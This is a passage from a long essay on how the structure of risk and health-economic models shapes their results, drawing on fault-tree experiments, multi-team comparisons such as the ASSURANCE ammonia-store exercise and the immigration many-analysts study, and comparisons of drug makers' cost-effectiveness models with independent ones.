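The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because on the same shortened tree the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to account for the missing branches, while the students made almost none. The comparison is rough, since only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one, but it suggests that knowing about cars helps. Even so, the mechanics gave "all other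 problems" less than half the share it should have had.

This experiment compares people's answers with those of others who saw the full tree, rather than with records of why cars fail. It therefore measures whether people are consistent, and the full-tree group may have been wrong too.

The shares also had to add up to 100, so we can't tell from them whether a shortened tree makes trouble seem rarer overall. That matters more for a risk assessment, because a regulator usually decides on the total. Slovic and colleagues report a second study in which people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures from all causes combined to be less likely than did people who saw the full tree. An omission can therefore misdirect attention among the known dangers and also make the whole system look safer, even to people who have just read that the list is probably incomplete. Including such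 a warning in a risk report may not protect its readers much.

### Why people don't allow for the gap

There are at least three possible explanations, and they have different consequences for anyone reading a sponsor's model.

The first explanation is availability. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and "ignition system" prompts more examples than "all other problems" does. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. A loose cable between the battery and the starter motor could count as a starting problem, but someone whose tree has no starting branch may remember it and file it under the battery. The last is credibility. Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree knew the subject and included the main causes. A small figure for "all other problems" would then be a sensible inference rather than a mistake.

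Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separated the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people thought of and how they sorted causes into categories. Biased availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. Ambiguity made the estimates worse where the tree's designer couldn't remove it from the causes or headings. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, although people had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like.

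The result for credibility is the most interesting one here. If people under-corrected because they trusted the author, a reader who knew that the operator had paid for the model could simply trust it less. But if they under-correct because the missing causes don't come to mind, suspicion isn't enough. A campaigner who distrusts every word of the waterworks' assessment still has to think of the maintenance crew opening a pressurised pipe. (This stretches a finding about cars a long way, and an openly hostile reader may search harder than a volunteer in an experiment.)

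Vague branch labels can also hide an omission from a reviewer who would otherwise have caught it. For example, analysts may label a branch "operator error" but count only control-room mistakes when they estimate its frequency. A reviewer who thinks of maintenance mistakes may then assume that the branch already covers them.

Later experiments looked at what people do when they try to fill the gap themselves. According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still failed to adjust completely, which agrees with the figures for the mechanics. In the same work, people asked for many reasons for failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people asked for only a few. Finding many reasons is hard, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems are rare.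 People with little knowledge relied on this feeling of difficulty, whereas people with more knowledge relied on the reasons they had recalled. A lay member of a review panel who struggles to name a tenth missing hazard may therefore be reassured, even though he struggles only because he knows little about the plant.

### One branch or two

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how the tree presented the causes it included. People judged a branch about equally troublesome whether they saw only its name or all its sub-causes too. But when the same problems were split into two branches, for example by separating the distribution system from the rest of the ignition system, people attributed about 30% more failures to them than when they formed a single branch.

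This lets a modeller steer estimates without changing any numbers. An operator that would rather blame its contractors than its equipment can split "contractor error" into errors by delivery drivers and errors by maintenance crews, and merge pumps, valves and sensors into "equipment". Experts who then divide 100 accidents among the branches will probably assign more to the contractors than they otherwise would. If the model uses their answers as probabilities, the tree's layout has changed the calculation. A reviewer who looks for omissions or implausible figures may find neither, because the tree still includes every pathway and each expert has answered honestly.

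Splitting doesn't have this effect when the frequencies come from records. Two valves that each fail once a year have two failures a year between them, whether the diagram shows them together or separately. If a screening cut-off removes small pieces, splitting a pathway can reduce its contribution to the calculated total even though it makes the pathway look larger to people.

People's probability judgments depend on how the possibilities are divided, a general tendency psychologists call partition dependence. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a theoretical work on how people judge probabilities, describes an example with two questions about the same event. When asked how probable it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, people think of two possibilities, and their answers are pulled towards 1/2. When asked how probable it is that the hottest day of the week will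 be Sunday, they think of seven, and their answers are pulled towards 1/7.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a mixture of what a person's evidence supports and an equal split among the categories on offer. In simplified form, if $b$ is the probability the evidence supports, $n$ the number of categories and $w$ the weight on the equal split, then

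$$\text{stated probability} = (1 - w)\,b + \frac{w}{n}$$

Suppose someone's evidence supports blaming the ignition for one failure in seven, and the weight $w$ he gives to an equal split across branches is 0.4. On a tree with seven branches, he states 14.3%. If the ignition is split into two branches, making eight in total, its share of the equal split rises from 1/7 to 2/8, and he states 0.6 × 1/7 + 0.4 × 2/8, or 18.6%. This 30% rise matches the car experiment only because the example uses a weight that produces it.

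The mixture can't account for the result with missing branches, however. An equal split among four categories gives each 25%. If students had kept the missing causes in mind, they would have started from 47% for "all other problems", and a pull towards 25% would have left them somewhere between the two. They actually answered 14%, so something else must have lowered the figure, and forgetting the causes is the obvious candidate.

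Partition dependence also varies more than the example of the hottest day suggests. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, a replication of experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, found the effect clearly in a question about the weather. In a question about a sports competition, the result depended on which statistical test the researchers used, and in a question about business no test showed the effect. The *Sampler* model predicts a stronger effect when people know less, and its account of earlier experiments agrees. The effect should therefore be fairly weak when an engineer estimates how often a familiar pump fails, and stronger in estimates of rare accidents, because even specialists have little evidence about them. Experts may still be affected, and *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava,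 Clemen and colleagues, 2016) includes the effect in a model for correcting probabilities that experts give in online surveys or workbooks.

### Periods and question wording

The choice of time period can also influence readers, because people don't seem to convert a probability from one period to another unprompted. Slovic and colleagues describe a pilot study on seat belts. A fatal accident happened about once in 3.5 million car trips, which makes wearing a seat belt seem hardly worthwhile. Over 50 years and some 40,000 trips, the probability of dying in a crash rises to about 1%, and the probability of at least one disabling injury rises to 33%. People who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered single trips, although the danger was the same. The researchers didn't know whether the change in attitude would last or affect seat belt use.

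Numerical estimates can be influenced in a similar way, sometimes greatly. In an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor, which Slovic and colleagues also describe, some people estimated how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die of it. Their average answer was 393. Others learned that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 in every 100,000. The wording of the question changed the estimate by a factor of more than 60, far more than splitting a branch did. Someone could therefore slant a model's parameters by choosing how to question the experts.

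The car experiments give only limited support to the claim that reviewers notice a slanted structure less readily than a distorted number. They show that people are poor at allowing for missing branches, but they didn't test how well people notice distorted numbers. The support would be stronger if the same mechanics had also examined a complete tree containing a false failure rate and had spotted the error.

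### Professional reviewers and people with a stake

The car experiments also don't show that a professional reviewer would do as badly as a mechanic filling in a questionnaire about a diagram, because the reviewer may have months, colleagues, the plant's records and a duty to look for gaps. Engineers do miss pathways in practice, though. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables that controlled several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the core.

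The Maeslant barrier is a pair of floating gates that close the waterway to Rotterdam during extreme storms and protect about 2 million people. The Dutch infrastructure agency, Rijkswaterstaat, uses fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability that the gates will fail to close. In a master's thesis, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, Waasdorp (2025) looked for events missing from this analysis and estimated the effect of three: poorly understood events, parts that deteriorate with age, and human interventions whose reliability nobody had verified. Including them could raise the estimated probability of failure about tenfold or reduce it by up to half, so leaving events out of a model can overstate risk as well as understate it. The estimates rest partly on expert judgment.

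Reviewers of the barrier also lacked some of the advantages they supposedly had over the mechanics. Rijkswaterstaat found in a 2022 statutory assessment that nobody could verify the analysis independently, because its assumptions, data and modelling approach weren't transparent enough. Reviewers who can't see how a model works are in a position closer to that of the students, who had only one diagram.

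None of this shows that anyone omits a pathway on purpose. In the car experiments, the researchers drew the trees and removed the branches, and the people who answered had nothing to gain from a low figure for "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues note that whoever informs the public about risks has considerable power to manipulate perceptions through format, but add that people may mislead themselves in the same way, through casual decisions about how to organise what they know. If someone forgets a branch while sketching a fault tree, the finished diagram makes it harder for them to remember it, whatever their interests.

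The experiments suggest why an interested party might be tempted to leave pathways out. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a plan to bury nuclear waste in salt by explaining how improbable each way the radioactivity could escape is. His audience may conclude that they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong. A shorter list would have worked better with that audience. Opponents are tempted to add pathways, and supporters of nuclear power complained about this at the time. One analyst wrote in 1972 that opponents could destroy a proposal just by dreaming up conditions, however improbable, under which it might do harm.

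## Several teams analysing the same case

Professional analysts build their own models, unlike the people in the car experiments, who filled in a diagram that a researcher had drawn. Researchers can see how much analysts' choices matter by giving several teams the same installation and comparing the results. Since the plant is identical, any disagreement must come from the analysts, their methods or their data.

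### Seven teams and one ammonia store

In ASSURANCE, a European research project that ran from May 1998 to April 2001, seven teams analysed the same ammonia store, which supplied a fertiliser plant. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a jetty and a loading station for road tankers. The teams came from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, the University of Bologna, and research institutes in France, Greece, the Netherlands and Finland. They received the same documents and could question the site's staff and visit the site once.

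The teams' results would have led a planner to very different decisions. Lauridsen and colleagues, who compared the analyses, found that estimates of how many people a single accident would affect at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. If a planner wanted to keep houses out of the area where a burst pressurised tank could release a concentration lethal to 1% of people, the boundary would be at 570 metres using one team's figures and 3,800 metres using another's.

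All the teams that calculated the number of people affected would still have found the store unacceptable. Dutch rules would allow an accident of that frequency to affect 10 people, and even the lowest estimate was twice that number. But the population was fictitious, and the organisers had made it denser than the real one so that differences between the teams' results would show. With fewer people nearby, the teams might have disagreed about whether the store was acceptable.

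The teams disagreed most about frequencies. They all assessed the same list of accidents, and for some accidents the highest estimate was thousands of times the lowest. The organisers then asked the teams to recalculate using some shared facts about the site, such as the length of each pipe. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for seven of the accidents, before and after the recalculation.

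| Accident | What the teams agreed on | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | Length, hours in use | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | Length | 6,800 | 44 |
| 20-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | Length | 100 | 15 |
| 4-inch pipe to the fertiliser plant breaks | Length, hours in use | 12 | 19 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or disconnects | Ship visits a year | 1,400 | 615 |
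| Road tanker's loading arm breaks or disconnects | Deliveries a year | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Road tanker's tank bursts | Deliveries a year | 150 | 3,100 |

### How much pipe to count

The 10-inch pipe best supports the view that structure matters more than numbers. Team 7 counted 900 metres of pipe, assumed it was always in use, and took a failure rate of 2 in 10 million per metre per year. Team 4 counted 100 metres, assumed 20 hours of use a year, and took a rate of 1 in 10 million. Those differences multiply to 9 × 438 × 2, or about 7,900, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between their estimates. Only the factor of 2 comes from disagreement about how often pipes break. When both teams recalculated with 10 metres of pipe and 8,000 hours of use, their estimates differed by exactly a factor of 2.

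How much pipe to count is a question of scope, while the hours of use are closer to a fact about the plant that somebody could have looked up. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute both differences to the teams' limited contact with the plant's staff and to ambiguous wording in the list of accidents. They regard these as shortcomings of the exercise rather than of risk analysis in general. That is fair, since a team with a real contract would have asked, although the person who answered would usually work for the operator.

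Agreeing on the length didn't make the estimates more accurate. Team 7's estimate fell by a factor of more than 90 when it adopted the common assumptions, although nobody had learned anything new about the pipe. A client who wrote "10 metres" into the terms of reference could have hired all seven teams and received seven low estimates that agreed.

However, the comparison of before and after does not isolate the effect of the common assumptions. Team 3 had assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours from the start, yet its estimate for the same pipe fell from 0.0004 to 0.0000046 a year, so it must have changed something else. Damage from outside, such as an impact on the pipe, had dominated its original estimate. For the road tanker's tank, the spread widened because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold on recalculation.

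### Failure causes and failure rates

Fixing the number of deliveries barely narrowed the gap between the teams' estimates for the road tanker's loading arm, because the teams had included different causes of failure. Team 3 divided the accident into a mechanical break in the arm, a tanker moving off by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected one. Published failure data existed only for the mechanical break, so the team had to guess the other three frequencies. These guesses made up most of its total of 0.0021 a year, compared with 0.000006 for the next highest estimate.

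Lauridsen and colleagues call Team 3's estimate exceptionally pessimistic and point out that the spread would be much smaller without it. But tankers do sometimes drive off while still connected, and a model that omits this pathway isn't better because most teams omitted it. Nobody knew the true frequency, so we can't tell from the exercise whether Team 3 exaggerated or the others left something out. The exercise does show that a fuller model often needs numbers for which there are no data, which gives an analyst who wants a low estimate a respectable reason to keep to a shorter list of pathways.

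The teams also chose very different values for ordinary parameters. For the ship's loading arm, two teams used a failure rate of 60 per million visits, while another used 6.8. Teams chose different handbooks, and some took different figures from the same source. After comparing all the scenarios, Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that analysts must pay particular attention to the quality of failure data.

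### Defining an accident

How the teams defined a scenario had large effects even when they all included the same accident. All of them considered a catastrophic rupture of the refrigerated tank, which has a steel inner wall and a concrete outer one. Some took this to mean that the tank vanished and released all its ammonia at once. Others assumed that the steel failed but the concrete held the liquid, so that ammonia escaped only by evaporating through the damaged roof. One assumed that 40% of the roof broke. The estimated distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres.

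Lauridsen and colleagues rated the sources of uncertainty by their importance to the final risk, and only the definition of the scenario received the maximum of five stars. Failure rates for loading arms and pressurised tanks received four, as did the choice between models for light, neutral and heavy gas. Differences in the earlier stage of identifying hazards and selecting scenarios received only two. The teams' scenarios differed a good deal in detail, but every team had found the most important hazardous events.

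This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which an interested party gets the result it wants by leaving a major hazard off the list. A competent reviewer would notice the omission, at least for an ammonia store. Someone who wanted a lower estimate would do better to keep "catastrophic rupture" on the list and define it as a hole in the roof. The ratings are qualitative judgments, though, and Lauridsen and colleagues warn that they don't apply to all plants. They also say that the low rating for hazard identification would mislead people trying to prevent accidents, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and possible preventive measures. Ammonia storage is also an old technology with familiar accidents, so the result may not carry over to a newer one.

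The choice of method could reverse a ranking. Team 6 counted how many independent failures an accident required, while the other six teams calculated frequencies. Team 6 put a burst road tanker among the most likely events, and the others put it among the least likely. One safeguard that almost never fails protects better than three poor ones, but counting safeguards ranks the three poor ones higher. The other six teams largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, though their figures differed enormously. The disagreement may therefore matter less than it appears to in the table when deciding which part of the plant to improve first.

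### What the exercise could measure

According to its description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the project was to address all types of uncertainty, but in the end only parameter uncertainty could be measured. Measuring the effect of a model's structure would have required feeding the same inputs into each team's model and comparing the outputs. But the events in the models overlapped only in part, so there was no common set of inputs. Lauridsen and colleagues therefore compared the structures in words. The exercise can't show what share of the total spread came from structure, and the large differences in its frequency tables reflect choices about pipe length and causes of failure as well as parameter uncertainty.

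Comparing teams also can't show the effect of a choice they all share. The project left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, so the disagreement between teams doesn't reflect how much those factors might add.

Each team's error range would have given little indication of how much the teams disagreed. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread of best estimates across teams.

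ASSURANCE provides very little evidence about motive, because nobody recorded what the teams hoped to find. None of them ran the store or wanted a licence for it, and Lauridsen and colleagues identify them only by number. Team 3 gave the highest frequency for seven of the eleven common accidents after the recalculation. Its choices leaned one way even though it had no known stake in the result, which is a reason for caution about inferring motive when the choices in a sponsored model do the same. Habitually cautious assumptions can also produce that pattern, and "analyst conservatism" has three stars in the ratings of importance.

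An earlier European exercise, which Amendola and others described in 1992, had eleven teams from authorities, research bodies, engineering firms and industry. This mix makes it possible to check whether industry's teams got lower figures than the authorities' teams. But there were fewer than three teams per group on average, and the seven disinterested teams were so far apart that only a very large difference between the groups would mean much.

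### Radioactivity in fruit and in wildlife

Two sets of comparisons from radiation protection reached opposite conclusions about why modellers' predictions differ. In the first, part of an International Atomic Energy Agency programme, modellers predicted how radioactive substances would contaminate fruit. Linkov and Burmistrov (2003), in *Model Uncertainty and Choices Made by Modelers*, reviewed the results for three scenarios. Where the description of a scenario was unclear, the first predictions differed by up to seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. After the modellers met several times and discussed their specific assumptions, the range narrowed to between one and three orders of magnitude, depending on the scenario.

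Linkov and Burmistrov also estimated how much of the spread came from uncertain parameters. They used a Monte Carlo calculation, which runs a model many times with parameter values drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Uncertain parameters may have contributed somewhat more than one order of magnitude to the spread. The greatest uncertainty came from how modellers interpreted the scenarios and the approximations they made.

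The gap between seven orders of magnitude and one is weaker support than it seems for the view that structure matters more than numbers, because the larger figure reflects both. Linkov and Burmistrov's "modeler uncertainty" includes how someone formulates the problem, implements a model and selects parameters based on a subjective reading of it. A modeller who misunderstands which fruit the scenario concerns will choose the wrong parameters as well. The seven-order spread also came from a first attempt at an unclear question, which a few meetings largely clarified. The final spread of one to three orders is not so far from what parameters alone could produce.

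The second set concerned radiation doses to wild animals and plants. According to a summary hosted by CEH, a British centre for ecological research, 15 models and approaches from several countries were each used in one or more exercises. Transfer parameters, which describe how much of a radioactive substance passes from the surroundings into an organism, contributed most to the variability between predictions. The working group recommended a handbook of agreed values, which would have made little sense if the modellers had been answering different questions.

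The two results probably differ because the organisers of the wildlife exercise had settled more in advance. The wildlife group compared a limited number of radioactive substances, and its scenarios used sites with extensive data, including Chernobyl. The organisers had already decided where the contamination was and which species mattered, so the modellers had fewer structural choices to disagree about. The ammonia store fits this explanation. The length of pipe produced much of the disagreement until the teams agreed on it, after which the failure rates mattered more.

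Whether structure or parameter values matter more may depend on how tightly the commission defines the problem, in which case the question has no general answer. Whoever writes the definition then has a good deal of influence. A comparison of several models can look like a dispute about parameters because the structural choices were made earlier and nobody varied them. The wildlife group included regulators and industry as well as researchers, but model developers predominated. The group suggested that later exercises should use cases that regulators and industry face, such as waste repositories and new power stations.

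### Seventy-one teams with known opinions

To test for motive, one needs to know what analysts want before they start. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke recorded something close to this in a social science experiment. They gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same survey data and asked them all whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and unemployment benefits. Before anyone worked with the data, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws in their own country should be tougher or more relaxed.

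Every team began by reproducing an earlier study that had found no effect. The teams then extended the analysis as they saw fit, estimating 1,253 statistical models in total. The results clustered around zero but ranged widely. At the 10th percentile, a one-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population reduced support by about 7 points, while at the 90th percentile it raised support by about 5.

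The organisers concluded that the researchers' characteristics didn't explain the differences. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the data and disagreed, although Breznau had helped run the original experiment. The original analysis compared researchers with different opinions who used the same type of model. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hides the effect of opinions, because opinions influence results through the choice of model. The same mistake is possible with risk models. If operators get low estimates by choosing a narrow scope, their estimates will appear to agree with regulators' when only models with the same scope are compared.

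Their own analysis leaves the choice of model free. After adjusting for such things as the researchers' disciplines and experience, they found that results from pro-immigration teams were 8.5 percentage points more positive than those from anti-immigration teams. They traced much of this to five decisions:

- whether to combine support for the various programmes into a single measure
- whether to measure immigration as the number of immigrants already in a country or as the yearly flow
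- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every country in the survey
- whether to include the 2016 survey

No single decision affected the results much, but combinations of decisions did. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results on average, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive. Borjas and Breznau calculate that the five decisions account for 68% of the difference in results between the two kinds of team, or 54% with another measure of a team's opinions.

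The 68% needs some care because it relies on an expected result for each combination, calculated as the average result of all the models that used it. If only anti-immigration teams used a combination, its average is those teams' own results, so the calculation partly uses the results to explain themselves. A better test would rerun each combination and check whether it gives a negative answer whoever uses it.

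Other researchers in the experiment had graded each team's design from a description of the model, without seeing its results. Moderate teams got the best grades, followed by anti-immigration teams and then pro-immigration teams. If those grades are right, reviewers can detect flaws in a biased structure even when they don't know the direction of the bias, which is evidence against the idea that structure escapes review. But the moderate teams' designs were also more conventional, and Borjas and Breznau accept that an unconventional design may be closer to the truth.

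### Whether the effect is real

The evidence that opinions influenced the results is weaker than these figures suggest. Without adjustments, the average result was +1.4 percentage points for pro-immigration teams, −0.8 for moderate teams and −1.9 for anti-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau themselves describe these differences as small. Only 9 of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration, and that label required just one member with that view, whereas a pro-immigration team needed a majority.

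Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the calculations and concluded that the effect is a statistical artifact. Their main objection is to the adjustment for discipline, which compared teams with the same mix of disciplines. Four teams had a mix that no other team shared, so the analysis in effect ignored their 80 estimates, which ran against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that those teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the weights and the measure of results from the original experiment.

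A critical Substack post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes more of Auspurg and Brüderl's case. They tried 84 versions of the analysis, and the effect was significant in only three, all of them Borjas and Breznau's preferred version or close variants of it. The effect appeared only after adjusting for discipline. Auspurg and Brüderl say that such an effect needs a theoretical reason, and they found none in the original article. Borjas and Breznau do give some reason, which is that disciplines differ in both their methods and their politics, but this doesn't explain why the adjustment should make the effect so much larger.

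In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied that the claim of a coding error is false and that nothing in the criticism calls for a correction. They had already run 883 versions, and 88% of these showed an effect at a fairly lenient significance threshold. The two pairs of researchers had the same data and ran hundreds of models between them, but got opposite answers because they varied different things. A robustness check covers only the alternatives that researchers choose to include, and high agreement among those alternatives is weak evidence of robustness if they share the disputed assumption.

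The effect may exist, but it isn't established. This experiment had too few teams to show it convincingly, and the result depends on how one codes disciplines. There is much better evidence that researchers with the same data and question can reach very different answers, and neither side of the dispute denies this.

### How close this comes to a test of motive

The design is still better suited to the question than the ammonia exercise. It recorded preferences before the analysis, held the data constant, and let the teams make their own structural choices. A strong link between preferences and choices would have been hard to attribute to differences in information.

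This study was not a risk assessment, and its researchers had opinions but no licence or contract at stake. Those who completed the task would be co-authors whatever they found. An operator with a plant to defend has a stronger reason to choose carefully, so the effect could be strong in risk assessment even if it was weak in this study. But a risk assessor may have to follow a standard or answer to a regulator, and so have less freedom than these teams had. An operator's preference for a low risk estimate is also seldom in doubt, whereas it's uncertain which result a supporter of immigration would prefer. A reader commented under the Substack post that some libertarians favour immigration because it might reduce support for the welfare state.

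No one recorded which models the teams tried and discarded. Borjas and Breznau can't tell whether people chose consciously, and they suggest an innocent explanation, that researchers may stop looking once they find a result that makes a good story. Such researchers would resemble the modelling team that rechecks only alarming figures. Their stopping would count as motivated under the counterfactual definition, since a different result would have kept them searching, but no one could confirm that it happened without a log of their work.

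Borjas and Breznau describe two peer-review experiments that directly tested whether reviewers judge the same study differently when its conclusion changes. In one from 1975, psychologists reviewed a manuscript comparing the well-being of student activists with that of other students. The versions differed only in their conclusion, and left-leaning reviewers ranked the manuscript higher when the activists came out better. In a more recent experiment, Norwegian researchers judged a fictitious study of relations between a majority and minorities, and those shown a left-liberal conclusion thought better of the same design than those shown the opposite conclusion. The experimenters assigned the conclusions at random, so the conclusions must have caused the difference in judgments. The reviewers were judging a study's structure rather than choosing one, but an analyst has to make the same judgment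 about his own work when he decides whether to keep a draft model.

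## Sponsors' models compared with independent ones

Unlike the researchers in the immigration experiment, who had opinions but nothing to sell, drug companies have a commercial interest in what their models show. In health economics, a company and a university group often build separate models of the same treatment for the same decision. These pairs are about the closest anyone has come to comparing an interested party's model directly with an independent one.

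Many of these pairs come from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to provide. In its early appraisals, the manufacturer submitted an economic model, and NICE commissioned a university group to assess the evidence and usually to produce its own estimate. Both sides calculated an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the extra cost of the new treatment divided by the extra health it brings:

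$$\text{ratio} = \frac{C_B - C_A}{E_B - E_A}$$

Here $C_B$ and $E_B$ are the cost and health effect of the new treatment, and $C_A$ and $E_A$ are those of the comparator, the treatment it would replace. Economists usually measure the health effect in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), in which a year of full health counts as one and a year of poor health as a fraction. A low ratio means the new treatment is good value, so its manufacturer wants a low one.

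Suppose a new drug costs £30,000 per patient and gives 4.5 QALYs, while the existing treatment costs £10,000 and gives 4. The new drug costs £20,000 more for 0.5 extra QALYs, or £40,000 per QALY gained. If the manufacturer estimates that the existing treatment gives 3.8 QALYs instead of 4, a 5% reduction, the ratio falls to about £28,600. The difference in QALYs is small compared with either treatment's total, so a slight change in either total can change the ratio substantially.

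These models estimate value for money rather than the probability of an accident, but they involve similar decisions. The comparator is like the baseline in a risk assessment, the time horizon is like the period the assessment covers, and the disease states patients can pass through are like its pathways. Modellers also have to extrapolate what happens to patients after the clinical trial ends. A company sponsoring a model wants a low cost-effectiveness ratio for its drug, much as an operator wants a low risk estimate for its plant.

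The size of any bias is less likely to carry over from drug models to accident models. Accident models depend more on judgment, because a drug model usually starts from trial data on patients, whereas a plant may never have had the accident its model describes. On the other hand, drug models can magnify a slight bias when they divide by a small difference, which doesn't happen when accident models add up frequencies.

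### Paired estimates in Britain

Miners, Garau and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, examined NICE's first 62 appraisals and found 27 in which they could compare the manufacturer's cost-effectiveness ratio with an independent one. These gave 54 pairs of estimates. The manufacturer's ratio was lower in 25 pairs, the same in 29 and never higher. With only one pair from each appraisal, it was lower in 21, the same in two and higher in four. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because a selection from the 54 pairs shouldn't contain four higher estimates if the full set has none. The first count presumably used a looser rule for calling two estimates "the same". On either count, the manufacturer's ratio was much more often lower than higher, which favours its product, but the counts don't show how large the differences were.

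Two years later, the economists Chauhan, Miners and Fischer tried to find the source of the gap. Their paper, *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions* (2007), compared the four parts of the ratio separately, using the 32 of the first 82 appraisals that had enough data. Chauhan's employer received some money from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), while Fischer worked mostly at NICE and Miners had worked there.

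If neither side tended to give higher figures, the manufacturer's figure would be higher about half the time. The table's last column gives the probability of a split this uneven occurring by chance.

| Part of the ratio | What favours the new treatment | Manufacturer's figure higher | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the new treatment | A lower figure | 9 of 32 | 0.010 |
| Cost of the comparator | A higher figure | 14 of 32 | 0.298 |
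| Health effect of the new treatment | A higher figure | 13 of 29 | 0.355 |
| Health effect of the comparator | A lower figure | 7 of 29 | 0.004 |

Manufacturers gave lower figures for what their products would cost and for how well patients would do on the existing treatment. They apparently didn't exaggerate how well their products worked, at least not often enough for it to show up in 29 appraisals.

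Either difference could come from the model's structure or from the numbers put into it. A manufacturer can make the existing treatment look poor by choosing a weak alternative as the baseline, or by using the same alternative as the university group but assuming a low response rate for it. It can lower the estimated cost of its drug by leaving out the clinic visits needed to monitor patients, or by including them at a low price.

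Chauhan and colleagues had meant to settle this by tracing the gap to specific inputs, such as drug prices or the risk that the disease would get worse. They gave up because the design and structure of the models "varied so markedly within each appraisal", and because the submissions often reported methods and results poorly. They managed to compare only one input, the time horizon, and neither side consistently used a longer one. Of 30 appraisals, the manufacturer used the longer horizon in 12, the university group in nine, and both used the same one in nine.

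The two sides built very different models, which gives some support to the view that structure matters but doesn't show that the differences in structure caused the gap. The study may also understate these differences. Chauhan and colleagues excluded eight appraisals in which the two sides measured health benefit in different units, and the models in those appraisals were presumably among the furthest apart in structure. Where the data left room for judgment, the researchers also made the choice that would minimise differences between the two sides.

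### Cancer drugs in Canada

The Canadian review procedure gives a better idea of the size of the gap. A company submitted its model of a cancer drug, and a panel of independent health economists changed the parts it doubted and calculated a low and a high estimate of the cost-effectiveness ratio. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* (Saluja, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) covers 73 uses of cancer drugs, submitted between 2011 and 2018.

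The companies' cost-effectiveness ratios averaged about $134,000 per QALY, while the panels' low estimates averaged $166,000 and their high estimates $365,000. The company's figure was below the panel's low estimate in 52 cases and above it in 14. At a threshold of $100,000 per QALY, 34% of the drugs were good value by the companies' figures, 22% by the panels' low estimates and 5% by their high estimates.

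Saluja and colleagues also counted the panels' objections. The panels objected to the time horizon for 50 of the 73 uses and to the values given to patients' quality of life for 36. Thirteen submissions ignored the cost of medicine thrown away in half-used vials. In ten, the panel doubted an indirect comparison between treatments that no trial had tested against each other. The panels objected to what they called model structure in only five submissions.

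The panels used "structure" in a narrow sense, so this isn't good evidence that structure hardly matters. The most common objection was about the time horizon, which is a boundary condition and therefore structural in the broader sense. Use of the label also varies within the Canadian reviews. An earlier study by Masucci and others, which Saluja and colleagues cite, reported model structure as an issue in 36% of submissions.

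The procedure also makes structural problems look small. A panel given a finished model can shorten the period or raise a cost and run it again, but cannot easily rebuild it. The panels revised the time horizon in 49 of the 50 cases where they objected to it, but revised the structure in only two of the five cases where they objected to that. When a panel leaves the structure unchanged, any advantage the company gained from it is in both sides' figures, so the difference between them doesn't show it.

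The disputes over the time horizon were really about extrapolation. Guidelines favour a lifetime horizon, so that the model counts all of a drug's effects on a patient. Some companies followed this convention and still got favourable results, because they projected that a portion of patients would live another 30 or 40 years. The panels found this clinically implausible and shortened the horizon, which removed those later years from the model. Two models can both cover a patient's lifetime and still disagree about how many patients are alive at the end of it, which may explain why Chauhan and colleagues found no difference in the length of the horizon in Britain.

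The gap in Canada came almost entirely from health effects, as the companies and the panels estimated similar extra costs. In Britain, the estimates of extra costs differed too. The Canadian sample contained only cancer drugs, and the panels started from the companies' own calculations, so bias in sponsors' models can't be expected to appear in any one part of the model.

### Separating structure from numbers

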